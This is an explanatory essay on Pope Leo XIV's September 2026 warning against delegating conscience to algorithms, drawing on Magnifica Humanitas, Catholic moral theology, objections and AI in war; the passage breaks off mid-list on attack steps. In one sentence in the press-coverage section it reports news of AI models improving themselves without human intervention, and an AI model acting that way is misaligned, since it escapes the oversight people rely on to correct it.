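# Pope Leo XIV's warning against delegating decisions of conscience to algorithms

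## What the pope said on 16 September 2026

At his general audience on Wednesday 16 September 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned thousands of pilgrims in St Peter's Square of the risk of "becoming accustomed to delegating to algorithms" a kind of decision that he called "the sole preserve of the human conscience". In the same sentence he said that relationships are tending to become less personal and more virtual. The quotations come from Leo XIV (2026), *Text of Pope Leo’s Sept. 16 general audience*, the English version that the Catholic Standard, a Washington newspaper, printed the next day.

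Leo, the former Cardinal Robert Prevost of Chicago, has led the Catholic Church since May 2025. Pepinster recalls in *Pope Leo warns of dangers of artificial intelligence* that Leo said on his election that responding to AI would be a priority. In a bulletin of 4 March, the Vatican (2026) repeated his explanation for choosing his name, which was that the Church now offers its social teaching in answer to another industrial revolution and to developments in AI. His namesake Leo XIII wrote *Rerum Novarum* (1891), the letter on labour and capital from which modern Catholic social teaching descends.

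A general audience is the pope's weekly public meeting with pilgrims, and its order hardly varies. A week earlier, Leo XIV gave his address in Italian at ten in the morning, summarised it in several other languages, greeted the groups present and closed with the Our Father and a blessing, according to the press office's bulletin, *General Audience* (Leo XIV, 2026). The address is short religious instruction, and popes do not normally use it to settle doctrine.

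His considered position on AI is in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), his first encyclical, whose stated purpose is to safeguard the human person in the time of AI. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter, and among the most significant teachings a pope can issue, according to JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* (2026). Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after *Rerum Novarum*, as Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) notes, and presented it at the Vatican on 25 May. It is 82 pages long, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, a Catholic News Service report on the website of the US bishops' conference. Leo said at the presentation that he had written it after listening to scientists, engineers, political leaders, parents and teachers, some of them enthusiastic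 about the technology and some afraid of it. He said AI "needs to be disarmed" and that he had chosen the strong word deliberately. He also said he had no technical answers to offer. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke alongside him and asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing".

Leo did not define "algorithm" or "delegating" in September, and both words are broad. An algorithm is a fixed procedure that turns inputs into an output, such as a points formula that a clerk could work out on paper or a trained AI model. Delegating a decision to an algorithm means letting it settle a question that a person would otherwise have to judge. A lender delegates when its software turns an applicant down before anyone opens the file, but a doctor who looks at a computed score and then makes up her own mind does not.

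### One sentence in a talk on community

The September talk was the third in a series on *Gaudium et Spes*, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 document on the Church in the modern world. Leo XIV (2026), in *Full text*, titled the talk "The human community" and discussed the document's second chapter (nos. 23 to 32). Like the council's bishops in that chapter, he began with the growing interdependence of human beings. On this view, interdependence is only a fact about the modern world. It has to grow into communion between persons, which requires each to respect the full dignity of the other.

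The passage on technology comes next, in the second of the talk's eleven paragraphs. Leo first says that technical development, the mass media, social media and the growing use of AI are "opening up new possibilities, breaking down barriers and bridging distances". In the same sentence, he then raises the two worries, about thinner relationships and about delegated decisions. He therefore credits AI with helping to bring people closer before he gives the warning that the world's press took up. The talk treats bringing people closer as a real good, since it is the subject of the whole chapter.

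He proposed a remedy for one of the two worries, saying that the Christian community seeks to make sure social relationships have "real substance and personal depth". He suggested no remedy for the delegating of decisions, whether a law, a design rule or advice to individual users.

Leo did not mention AI again after that paragraph. He moved on to the council's teaching that people should live as one family, that the human person is the subject and goal of every social institution, and that diversity enriches peoples rather than threatens them. He gave the council's definition of the common good, roughly the social conditions that let groups and individuals reach their own fulfilment. He then listed the practical consequences the bishops had drawn: respect for the person, respect for adversaries, equality, and a turn away from individualism. At the end he named human dignity, social justice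 and free participation in building the common good as criteria for judging "today's social and political projects". A reader can fairly easily apply those criteria to an automated benefits office or a hiring program, though Leo did not do so himself.

Pilgrims who had followed the series had heard the pope speak about conscience the week before. In that talk, on human dignity, he singled out conscience, freedom and the capacity to seek the truth as three expressions of that dignity, according to Rome Reports' *Human Dignity* (2026). In Catholic teaching, conscience is, in short, a person's own judgment that an act is right or wrong.

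### A habit, and a class of decisions without examples

The pope warned of a risk that people who repeatedly hand decisions over to machines will get used to it and stop noticing that the questions were theirs to answer. He did not say that anyone who consults a machine does wrong, or that handing over a single decision does harm. His warning is a prediction about behaviour, so evidence can count for or against it. A case in which a program chose better than a person would not refute it, because people can also get used to an arrangement that works well, and they probably acquire the habit fastest when the program has a good record.

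He also limited the decisions he had in mind. On almost any reading, the limit excludes many automated choices, such as the order of search results or the route a van takes. But it is close to circular to say that people ought not to hand over the decisions that only conscience may make. Nearly everyone could agree with that and still disagree about every actual case, because Leo gave no example and no test for identifying these decisions. His warning might or might not cover a judge setting bail, an official stopping a payment, relatives at a hospital bed, or someone asking a chatbot whether to report a colleague.

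Leo's warning can be read narrowly, as covering a person's decisions about what they themselves ought to do, where the moral judgment is theirs because the act is theirs. It can also be read broadly, as covering any decision that seriously affects somebody's life, whoever makes it. The phrase "sole preserve of the human conscience" favours the narrow reading, but Leo's remarks to other audiences in the same months suggest the broad one.

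The narrow wording also appears in the Italian, so it does not come from translation. Sky TG24's *AI, Papa* (2026) quotes the risk as being to "abituarsi a delegare agli algoritmi" decisions that "spettano solo alla coscienza umana" (to get used to delegating to algorithms decisions that belong only to human conscience). Portuguese and Polish reports from the same day also have equivalents of "get used to", and of "only" and "conscience" in the same places.

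### How the press reported it

The paraphrases were looser. *Papa faz alerta contra a dependência dos algoritmos* (2026), a report by the French news agency AFP published in Portuguese by Estado de Minas, opened with a temptation to delegate decisions that belong exclusively to human *responsibility*, though it quoted the sentence correctly further down. Responsibility is a broader term than conscience, which belongs to one person at a time. A company or a ministry can hold responsibility, lawyers can divide it among several parties, and an official can arguably discharge it by approving what a machine proposes. AFP also linked the remark to the preceding weeks' news of security incidents, AI models that had begun to improve themselves without human intervention, and calls for a slowdown from executives at OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. That background explains why editors wanted the line, but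 Leo mentioned none of it in the talk.

Headline writers turned the risk the pope described into an order. Sky TG24 reported the pope as saying "never delegate", and opened its article with an imperative in quotation marks, a few lines above the real quotation. PCH24.pl's *Papież Leon XIV o AI* (2026), a Polish report based on the Catholic agency KAI, carried the headline "let us not entrust human conscience to algorithms". This also changed the pope's meaning, because he had said that people might hand over decisions, not conscience itself.

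The biggest departure was in a Hungarian report from the news agency MTI, which Ancsy (2026) posted in *XIV. Leó pápa*. According to the report, the pope thought that machine thinking, as it replaces more and more human action, "anaesthetises" people to crimes against life, whether murder, genocide, abortion, euthanasia or suicide. If he had said that, it would matter a great deal, because abortion and euthanasia would be the missing examples of the decisions he was worried about.

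The English text does not say this. The list comes five paragraphs after the passage on algorithms, in a long quotation from no. 27 of *Gaudium et Spes*, where the council's bishops in 1965 named offences against human life and dignity, among them slavery, torture and degrading conditions of work. Leo introduced the quotation under the heading of respect for the human person and did not connect it to technology. KAI, which drew on the Vatican's website, also kept the two passages separate. The verb "anaesthetises" could have come from a spoken aside in the square, but AFP, Sky TG24 and KAI mention none. More probably, someone merged the two passages while cutting the talk down to a few lines.

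Catholic reporters in Rome did not treat the algorithms as the main news. *Pope Leo urges unity as 'human community' amid AI, division* (Cardiel, 2026) led with the diversity of peoples and with conflict as a fruit of sin. *Pope Leo warns technology cannot replace the value of human relationships* (Peterson, 2026) led with the need for humanity to see itself as one community, and discussed AI mainly for its effect on relationships. Both reflect the talk as a whole more faithfully than reports that led with algorithms.

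### The other addresses, August to December

Leo's warning was one sentence in a talk on another subject. He also spoke about AI to specialist audiences before and after that talk, and some of those remarks are more specific.

On 21 August he received the International Catholic Legislators Network, a group of Catholic politicians whose annual meeting was about AI. Leo XIV (2026), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, told them that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely". He wanted laws that protect users from exploitation, preserve privacy and require transparency, and he quoted no. 106 of *Magnifica Humanitas* on the need for strong laws, independent supervision, users who understand the technology and politicians who accept their own responsibility for it. He also warned of a "subtle form of domination" that appears when algorithms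 determine who is seen and who stays invisible, and when firms put the optimisation of their systems above the dignity of workers. This warning concerned harm to the people subject to algorithms, rather than the weakening of anyone's conscience.

A week later, on 28 August, the pope received members of the Institut International des Sciences Administratives, which studies public administration. In *Audience with members of the “Institut International des Sciences Administratives”*, Leo XIV (2026) wondered whether people will be able to control these machines in future. He then called it a serious present problem that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines", again without giving an example. This is the closest precedent for the September remark, but in August he described the delegation as already happening, whereas in September he warned that people risk making it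 a habit. The August remark also covers a broader, or at least vaguer, class of decisions, since "concerning human life" might mean matters of life and death or anything that shapes how a person lives. The second sense would have been natural to an audience of administrators.

In late September, he returned to the subject in more general terms. The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns* reports that he urged a conference in Rome to make innovation serve human dignity. Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo calls for ‘responsible and discerning approach’ to AI, climate change* takes the quotation in its title from another address.

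The fullest statement came on 30 October, six weeks after the audience. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's body for bioethics, had organised a meeting on the future of AI together with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Among those present were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute. Leo offered them five considerations, which Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* sets out:

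1. The future of AI is not fixed in advance.
2. Machines are tools and not persons. Leo objected here to proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood, on the ground that people who suffer harm could find themselves facing "a faceless entity" with no human answerable.
3. "Certain decisions must never be delegated."
4. Intelligent technologies must serve the common good.
5. The ethical principles are largely known already, and what the world lacks is institutions, above all international ones, able to put them into practice. Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), an Associated Press report, took this as the main point.

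The third consideration restates the September remark more strongly. In September the pope described a risk, but by the end of October he was stating a prohibition and using the word "never", which Sky TG24 had attributed to him before he said it. He also gave examples this time, saying that a person whose name is put on a target list or in a border control database is in danger of being reduced to a mere data point. He wanted people to keep "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" at all times over any decision that concerns someone's life or liberty, or the use of force.

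A person has to make a decision that must never be delegated, whereas a machine may perhaps make one that must only remain subject to oversight, so long as a person can check, change or stop it. Suppose the border database software flags a traveller, an officer reads the file for half a minute and agrees, and the traveller misses the flight. This might meet the standard of oversight, depending on how informed the officer was and how free to disagree. It is much less clear that it meets the standard of non-delegation, because the officer may only have confirmed what the software had already determined. The habit Leo described in September is a reason to doubt that the two standards are equivalent in practice, since someone used to agreeing with a system oversees it in name only.

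The encyclical, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026), gives an earlier hint of how he might reconcile them. He wrote that "responsibility must be clearly defined at every stage", from the people who design AI systems to those who rely on them for concrete decisions. He therefore accepts that people will rely on AI for some concrete decisions, and asks that someone identifiable answer for each. This fits poorly with a general ban on machine advice, and better with a short list of forbidden cases and a duty to answer for all other decisions.

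On 2 December Leo met participants in a summit of Nobel peace laureates whose programme covered nuclear weapons, the climate and AI. Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes 'an instrument* reports that he encouraged them to keep working so that AI "may become an instrument of peace" and does not serve division, domination or violence. He spoke about the purpose of the technology, and the article includes no remarks from him about who should make decisions.

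### Whether he wants AI to slow down

Because the September remark came during an argument about slowing AI, some readers took it as a contribution to that argument. On the day of the audience, Wysocki (2026) wrote in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, in the Jesuit magazine *America*, that the pope had been talking about a pause "long before this recent pandemonium".

The most relevant text is no. 106 of the encyclical, which Leo quoted again to the administrative scientists on 28 August. He wrote that a call for prudence, for rigorous evaluation and "even, at times, a slower pace in adopting AI" is not opposition to progress but "responsible care for the human family". Michigan Public presented the line as a reply to executives who resist restrictions on AI development, and it does support people who want to go slower. The wording is modest, though, because he defended calls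 for a slower pace only "at times" and did not set a pace himself. He was also referring to the pace of *adopting* AI, which is what hospitals, courts and ministries do. Training a more powerful model is a different activity, and a government could slow either one without slowing the other.

No. 106 does not go as far as calling for a pause, if "pause" means a halt to development. Leo did not ask for a halt when he spoke on 21 August, 28 August or 16 September, and on 16 September he did not mention speed at all. His five considerations of 30 October do not include a halt either, though the first, that the future of AI is open, is compatible with one. But he told the legislators to guide innovation, and by the autumn his most insistent practical demand was for international institutions.

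In their coverage of the September remark, AFP, Sky TG24, KAI and MTI quoted only the pope and reported no reply from an AI company or a government. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* reported praise from Tegmark, but in connection with the October meeting, which his own institute had helped to organise.

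## Why Catholic teaching says conscience cannot be delegated to a machine

Leo did not explain on 16 September why he thinks some decisions belong to conscience alone. The reasons are in older texts, beginning with the council document *Gaudium et Spes* (Vatican, 1965), which he was explaining to the pilgrims that month. No. 16 describes conscience as the place where a person discovers a moral law that he did not make and has to obey. It calls conscience "the most secret core and sanctuary of a man", where he is alone with God. No. 17 adds that human dignity requires people to act on a free choice "prompted from within", rather than on blind impulse or outside pressure, and that each person will answer to God for his own life.

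Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian on whom much Catholic moral thought relies, argued in *Whether conscience be a power?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, that conscience is an act in which a person applies what he knows to an individual case. The general knowledge comes from synderesis, Aquinas's term for a lasting disposition by which a person grasps first principles, such as that one should do good and avoid evil. In applying this knowledge, a person may recognise that he has done something, judge that he should or should not do something, or judge afterwards that he acted well or badly. The modern definition is close to this. The American bishops' (USCCB) edition of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic teaching, defines conscience as "a judgment of reason" about a concrete act that a person is going to perform, is performing or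 has performed.

Aquinas argued that conscience is an act rather than a power of the soul, because people can lay conscience aside but cannot lay aside a power. His argument bears on machines because an act exists only if someone performs it. A benefits office may employ forty conscientious people and still stop a payment without any of them asking whether it is right to do so.

In a talk on dignity a week before the warning, Leo XIV linked conscience to truth and freedom. He described conscience as where a person recognises the truth as true, and freedom as what makes him responsible for his own decisions. On this view, a person given a correct answer from outside still has to see that it is correct and act on it as his own.

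These definitions favour the narrow reading of the September remark, which confines it to a person's own conduct. But a decision about somebody else's life is usually also an act by the person who makes it. When a head teacher expels a pupil, her conscience can judge that act. The difficulty arises when software makes the decision, because no person acts at that moment and the only human act was installing the software earlier.

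### Choices and decisions

Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor, drew the distinction between choosing and deciding that later Vatican texts rely on in a June 2024 speech to G7 leaders. According to *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (Francis, 2024), a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using either well-defined criteria or statistical inference. Human beings choose too, but they can also decide "in their hearts". Such a decision demands a practical evaluation, which Francis connected with phronesis, the Greek philosophers' word for the practical wisdom needed to tell what is worth doing in the circumstances. A person needs phronesis to know whether to go to the hospital tonight and sit with an estranged father, even if a route planner can find the quickest way there. Francis concluded that decision-making "must always be left to the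 human person".

Francis established part of this point by definition. If only persons decide, then a lender's software that turns an applicant down has made a choice rather than a decision, but the applicant is still refused the loan. The distinction identifies what a machine's choice lacks, but showing that this matters in a particular case takes further argument. Francis gave some of that argument when he said that algorithms are neither objective nor neutral, that they can examine only what someone has put into numbers, and that people would have no hope if they had to depend on machines for decisions about their own lives. He also asked for "proper human control" over the choices that AI programs make, which implies that the programs will continue to make them.

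Francis told the G7 that generative AI develops no new analyses or concepts and only rearranges what it finds. This is not true of the strongest current models, but the distinction does not depend on that claim, since a system can be original without evaluating whether something is worth doing.

Seven months later, two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, built the distinction into a general account of AI. *Antiqua et Nova* argues that people use the word "intelligence" in two senses. In a human being, it is a faculty of the whole person that grows through bodily experience, emotion and relationships. In AI, it means performing tasks, and researchers assess it by whether the output is appropriate, however the system produced it. The document concludes that, of the two, only the human being is a moral agent, someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences.

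Responsibility follows from agency, so if a machine cannot be the full moral cause of anything, people need to know who is. The departments want someone to be accountable at each stage of a decision made with AI. After quoting Francis on choosing and deciding, they say that ordinary users who give AI a task and follow its results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". The departments assume that people will delegate. They warn users against depending too heavily on AI for their decisions, but do not tell them to stop using it to make decisions.

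In no. 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes that AI systems have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know "from within" what love or responsibility means. In his view they also lack a moral conscience, because they do not judge right and wrong, grasp the ultimate meaning of a situation or take responsibility for the consequences. He regards what engineers call learning as statistical adaptation to data and feedback, whereas people grow through choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity. He explains in no. 97 that he raises these points because human intelligence "with its conscience and freedom" should always guide technology and set its limits.

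He applies these claims in no. 198, in the chapter on war, where he discusses "artificial moral agents", machines that supposedly distinguish right from wrong more consistently than people do. He replies that moral judgment is more than calculation, because it involves "conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person". He concludes that nobody may entrust lethal "or otherwise irreversible" decisions to artificial systems. His reasoning is not specific to weapons, so if it is sound, it should apply to any decision that needs moral judgment.

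### The argument in steps

The three texts together support an argument of roughly this form:

1. Some decisions need moral judgment as well as a correct output.
2. Moral judgment needs a conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person.
3. AI systems have none of these.
4. Therefore, when people leave such a decision to an AI system, nobody has morally judged it.

This conclusion only describes a situation. Forbidding it requires a further premise, that it is wrong to let a decision of that kind go unjudged. Leo seems to regard this premise as obvious, and none of the three texts argues for it at length.

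Few people would deny that some decisions need moral judgment, though they would disagree about which ones. That claim is philosophical, and so is the account of what moral judgment needs. Catholics have theological grounds for the account, since they believe that God's voice echoes in conscience and that he created the other person in his image. A reader can accept it without those beliefs if Edward Harcourt, a philosopher who writes for Oxford's AI ethics blog, is right in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*. He observes that people give one another names rather than numbers, and that they treat a dead body with solemnity although its intelligence has gone. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Cora Diamond, who called such habits "modes of response". In his view, these habits come before any doctrine, and religions and ethical theories are later attempts to spell out what they express.

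The claim that AI has no conscience is the most mixed of the premises, and the most disputed. It is partly empirical, because it concerns what goes on inside existing systems. Joshua Hochschild, a philosopher at Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland, points out in National Catholic Register's *No, AI Isn’t Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment* (2026) that Leo gives no arguments for no. 99. He lists three kinds that Leo could have given:

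- **Theological.** The Church teaches that God directly creates each human soul, which would make human consciousness fundamentally different from anything an engineer can produce.
- **Philosophical.** In the tradition of Aristotle, a human being is a single whole that a unifying principle organises, and this may explain how the mind grasps universal concepts that no physical thing fully embodies.
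- **Common sense.** Nobody thinks that a thermostat feels the temperature, so there is no reason to think that a more complicated device feels anything either.

Hochschild concedes that common sense will not settle the matter, because many people in the technology industry find it just as obvious that minds are patterns of physical activity.

In *SSE Riga Associate Professor Dmitrijs Kravcenko on §99 of Magnifica Humanitas*, Kravcenko asks how Leo can be so sure in no. 99 of what AI systems lack. One paragraph earlier, Leo admits that everyone, including the designers, has a limited understanding of how these systems work, and that developers "cultivate" them more than they build them. Kravcenko cites research by Anthropic that identified 171 representations of emotions inside one of its models and found that they influence what the model writes. He also cites a 2023 report that concluded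 no current AI system was conscious but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Olah, the Anthropic co-founder, told the audience at the encyclical's launch about such internal states and said he did not know what they meant.

Cardinal Michael Czerny, who also spoke that day, was more cautious than the document he was helping to present. In *Address by His Eminence Cardinal Michael Czerny* (2026), he said that whether advanced AI could have "consciousness or conscience" is a serious philosophical question that remains open to various interpretations. He used both terms because the Italian word *coscienza* can mean either. Italian reports of Leo's September remark also use *coscienza*, but "conscience" is much the more likely meaning there because he was speaking about *Gaudium et Spes*.

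The argument requires only that machines lack a conscience. A dog feels pain, but nobody supposes that it has a conscience or holds it morally responsible for biting someone. Proof that a model had feelings would therefore contradict part of no. 99 without showing that the model could be responsible for a decision. Responsibility is also partly social, because anyone who wants an explanation, an apology or damages has to get them from a person or an organisation.

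Kravcenko's objection is stronger against claims about the future. In 2025 the Vatican departments wrote that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. Leo goes further in a passage that appears in Spirituality & Practice's *Magnifica Humanitas*, writing that no computational system, "however sophisticated", can create a conscience that discerns good from evil. No study of present systems could establish that, and Leo warns in no. 98 that statements about AI quickly go out of date. His claim has to rest on the theological or philosophical reasons that Hochschild gives, which Leo does not include.

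### Objections and replies

Defenders of artificial moral agents think the Catholic argument rests on the wrong requirement. They say that nobody has ever observed another person's conscience and that patients trust a surgeon because of what she does, so a machine that consistently acts well deserves the same trust. In a doctoral thesis on moral machines, Mroz examines one way to make this precise, the "moral Turing test", which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its moral answers from a person's.

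The Catholic reply is that a good record shows that a system gives the right answers, which is only part of what people want from a moral judgment. This is plainly true in some cases. If a program composes and sends an apology, the injured person has not received an apology from anyone, however good the words are. Forgiving, promising and blaming are similar, because part of what they mean is that a particular person did them. But a diabetic who needs insulin mainly wants the dose to be correct, and cares much less about who worked it out. The reply succeeds where people are owed a judgment from another person, but the Vatican texts do not show how many decisions are like that.

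Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, would ask whether officials or a program would do less harm. If officials wrongly refuse five claimants in every hundred and a program wrongly refuses two, keeping the officials for the sake of conscience denies three more people in every hundred money they are owed. Knowing that a person considered their case may not comfort them much. Francis rejected the assumption that only results matter when he told the G7 that an ethical decision takes into account values and duties as well as outcomes. Many non-religious philosophers would agree with him, but anyone who keeps the officials for this reason still has to justify the extra refusals to the people affected.

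Catholic teaching has a better answer in many cases. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* says that everyone must make use of the means to form his conscience. One can easily infer that an official who knows a program is accurate but refuses to look at its findings has not prepared herself to judge. She should consult it and then decide. Catholic teaching and the consequentialist then disagree only about cases where her judgment makes the result worse, for instance because she overrules the program mostly when it is right. How often people do that is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between courts and hospitals.

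Critics also point out that human conscience is often wrong or prejudiced. Catholic tradition accepted this long ago. *Gaudium et Spes* (1965) says that conscience "frequently errs" through invincible ignorance, which is ignorance a person could not have overcome, and that it keeps its dignity when it does. Aquinas had asked in *Question Seventeen* of his disputed questions on truth whether a false conscience binds, and whether conscience binds more than a superior's command. Modern teaching holds that a person must always obey the certain judgment of his conscience, although some of its errors are his own fault. Because the authority of conscience never rested on its accuracy, a machine does not acquire that authority by being more accurate.

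This defence works best for decisions about one's own life. Someone who wrongly concludes that she has to resign bears much of the harm herself, but when a prejudiced landlord turns a family away, the harm falls on the family, and the dignity of the landlord's conscience doesn't help them. Because he thinks people grow through mistakes and forgiveness, Leo could answer that the landlord may come to feel remorse and change. But engineers can also correct a biased program, sometimes much faster. More convincingly, he writes in no. 102 that AI systems reproduce their designers' stereotypes while appearing neutral. A family can accuse a landlord it suspects of prejudice, but it may never learn that it has reason to suspect a scoring system that rejects it.

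People handed over moral decisions long before there were computers. Drivers keep to speed limits set by others, patients follow their doctors' advice, hospitals consult ethics committees, and Catholics take guidance from popes. If delegating to a machine is wrong because the individual has not judged for himself, these practices look wrong too. A defender of the argument can reply that committee members bring their consciences to the case, and that the people who wrote a rule at least brought theirs to cases of that kind. An official applying the rule can also notice that its writers never imagined the case in front of her. A trained model is not written in that way, because developers do not directly design every detail of it, as Leo says in no. 98.

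Still, a clerk who applies a rule without considering the person it affects has not performed an act of conscience either, so the argument counts against him as much as against software. To be consistent, its defenders have to accept that it is a criticism of thoughtless bureaucracy in general. AI makes that criticism more pressing because it allows so few people to process so many more cases.

The new element may be how much people can delegate. Collins (2026), in *The Pope is asking the right questions about AI*, argued that delegation starts with what to read, what to prioritise and how to organise one's time, and rarely with moral questions. By the time a moral question arrives, the habit of judging has weakened. A critique of the encyclical on the New York Academy of Sciences website similarly argues that people keep their moral capacities by exercising them, as the Church has always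 held about virtue, and will lose them if they steadily hand machines the work that calls for judgment. Harcourt expects practical judgment to wither through deference even where an uncritical human remains formally involved in each decision ("in the loop").

The bishops of 1965 had a comparable fear, that a conscience could gradually become "practically sightless." They blamed habitual sin, however, and getting used to a helpful program is not obviously a sin. Collins offers no measurements to support his prediction. If he is right, Leo's warning has an awkward gap. It covers only decisions that belong to conscience alone, but people would be losing the ability to make those decisions while handing over harmless ones.

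The Vatican's teaching on responsibility suggests a further objection. If users answer for the power they delegate, someone is always responsible, and perhaps the argument proves only that delegating does not remove responsibility. A farmer is responsible for his dog, but he does nothing wrong by leaving it to guard the yard. Leo XIV (2026) said at the launch of the encyclical that "decisions about technology must never be separated from conscience and responsibility". This fits the objection, since installing a system is a decision about technology that a person makes.

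The defender can reply with Aquinas's definition of conscience as the application of knowledge to an individual case, since whoever installs a system judges a policy. A bank director who approved fraud-detection software may be responsible for every account it freezes, but she has not considered each customer's case. Whether she needed to depends on how the freeze affects the customer. If he is without a card for an hour, a sound policy and a phone number to call are probably enough. If he loses his home, he can reasonably say that someone should have looked at his case before freezing the account.

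So the reply justifies a ban on delegating only those decisions in which people are owed individual consideration, which may be why no. 198 explicitly prohibits delegating only lethal and irreversible decisions. For other decisions, the usual proposal is oversight. David Kirchhoffer, who directs a bioethics centre in Queensland, told OSV News that developers should build human oversight into all AI, especially at key decision points, and that moral responsibility should rest with the people who exercise that oversight. He saw a danger of people giving up their responsibility to AI, "or having it taken from them". The second possibility is important because an employee whose manager marks her down whenever she overrules the program has not chosen to give up her responsibility.

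### Why give a machine values at all

At the end of no. 198, Leo XIV writes that although machines cannot judge morally, it remains important to instil values and sound judgment in them "as far as possible". His aim is for AI systems to set appropriate boundaries and contribute to a "moral ecosystem" in which people are better able to listen to their own consciences.

A comparison in no. 111 helps explain why we might want sound judgment in a machine that cannot judge. Leo tells developers that they resemble the creators of artistic and literary works, who have to consider the values their work conveys. A novel has no conscience, but it can be cruel or humane, and it can leave its readers more or less attentive to other people. Software can differ in the same way. A hiring tool that shows the manager an applicant's own explanation for a gap in her career makes it easier for him to judge her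 fairly than one that displays a number. Boundaries are useful for a similar reason. If a model refuses to help a user poison someone, the refusal protects the victim whether or not the model understands why poisoning is wrong.

The concession therefore does not refute the argument, but it makes the habit Leo fears harder to avoid, since users will seldom have reason to disagree with a system whose values are good. Leo does not discuss this problem, though in no. 107 he raises the separate question of who should choose the values.

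### A test for which decisions the argument covers

The reasons in these texts suggest four questions for recognising which decisions a person, rather than a machine, has to make. The list is a reconstruction and does not appear in any Vatican document.

- **Is the harm irreversible?** Leo's prohibition in no. 198 extends from lethal decisions to others that nobody can undo.
- **Does the decision judge a person's worth?** In no. 103 Leo objects to letting an algorithm select "who is worthy or not" when nobody bears responsibility for the judgment.
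- **Might the right answer call for mercy?** Leo borrows a phrase from Francis in no. 102 to say that automated systems do not know compassion, forgiveness or the hope that people can change.
- **Must someone answer for it to the person affected?** In no. 105 Leo wants it to be possible to identify who must justify a decision and put right any harm.

A decision may get a "yes" to one of the four questions and still not require a conscience. Deleting old files is irreversible, but a program can usually do it without one. A librarian may waive a fine out of mercy, but hardly anyone would object if the library's software did it instead. For the choice of a van's route on an ordinary day, the answer to all four questions is clearly "no".

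The answers are very different when a school expels a pupil. She loses months of school she cannot get back, the school judges her character, a second chance might be better, and her parents are entitled to hear the reasons from the head teacher. The questions also identify some entirely personal decisions, such as whether to forgive a brother. That decision involves mercy, and only one person can give the brother the answer he is owed.

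The questions do not settle how much a person has to do to have made the decision. A head teacher who listens to the pupil, reads the file and only then looks at the program's recommendation has judged the case, even if she agrees with the program. If she sees the recommendation first and reads the file to confirm it, it is much less clear whether she has judged the case.

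## Decisions to kill in war

Leo XIV's most explicit limits on what people may delegate to machines concern war. In no. 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he writes, "It is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". He supplements his general argument about conscience with reasons specific to war, writing that AI makes conflict faster and more impersonal, lowers the threshold for violence, turns defence into the prediction of threats and reduces victims to data. In no. 197, he draws on *Antiqua et Nova* to raise the concern that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible", when armed force should be a last resort in legitimate self-defence. These reasons apply regardless of what goes on inside a machine. Even if its weapons choose their targets perfectly, a government that risks no soldiers when it attacks has one less reason to hold back.

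Leo also expects AI to "accustom us to the idea that violence is inevitable" and needs only to be optimised. He later gave much the same warning about habit in September, but in this earlier passage whole societies acquire the habit, including people who never touch a weapon.

No. 199 gives three criteria for judging military uses of AI. The first is personal responsibility. People find it easier to give up responsibility when a decision to strike is automated or opaque, so Leo wants an identifiable and verifiable chain of responsibility that includes those who design, train, authorise and use the technology. The second is time for moral judgment. AI speeds up decisions, but speed should never be the overriding reason for an irreversible act in war. The third is the protection of civilians. Leo thinks any technology that makes it easier to attack without seeing a human face lowers the moral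 threshold of conflict.

He turns these criteria into requirements in no. 200. Investigators must be able to reconstruct how a military system reached a decision, so that blame does not fall on "the machine". Lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", and armies may not delegate it to "opaque or automated processes". He also wants an international framework to curb the arms race and protect civilians and the infrastructure they need to survive.

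Leo's warning leaves open what counts as the decision to kill. Suppose a commander launches a drone over ten kilometres of front with instructions to attack any tank it finds. He can claim that he made the decision at launch and the drone only carried it out. On a stricter reading, the decision is whether to attack a particular tank and the people inside it, and nobody made that decision. The stricter reading fits Leo's reasoning better, because he says moral judgment involves recognising the other as a person, and the commander did not know these people were there.

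Meeting the criteria would not make an attack right either. Leo writes that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable. He rejects most justifications for starting wars and in no. 192 calls the theory of "just war" outdated, though he keeps a right to self-defence in the strictest sense. He also keeps the old limits on how wars are fought. In no. 199 he repeats the duty to tell combatants from civilians, a central rule of both just war theory and the law of armed conflict.

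### The steps of an attack

Software can enter an attack at several points. Suppose an army is looking for a mortar team that has been shelling a town.

1. *Detect.* A drone's camera picks up a vehicle at the edge of a wood. Software can do this, and it can monitor far more video than people can.
2. *Classify.* The vehicle may be carrying a mortar, or it may be a farmer's truck. An image-recognition model can produce a label and a confidence score.
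3. *Select.* Someone chooses this vehicle over other possible targets and weighs the military gain against the likely harm to civilians nearby. Software can rank the targets and estimate how many people are in the next house.
4. *Approve.* A person with authority says yes or no. Software replaces that person only if a commander has set the system to attack without asking.
5. *Strike.* An operator guides the weapon to the target, or the weapon guides itself.

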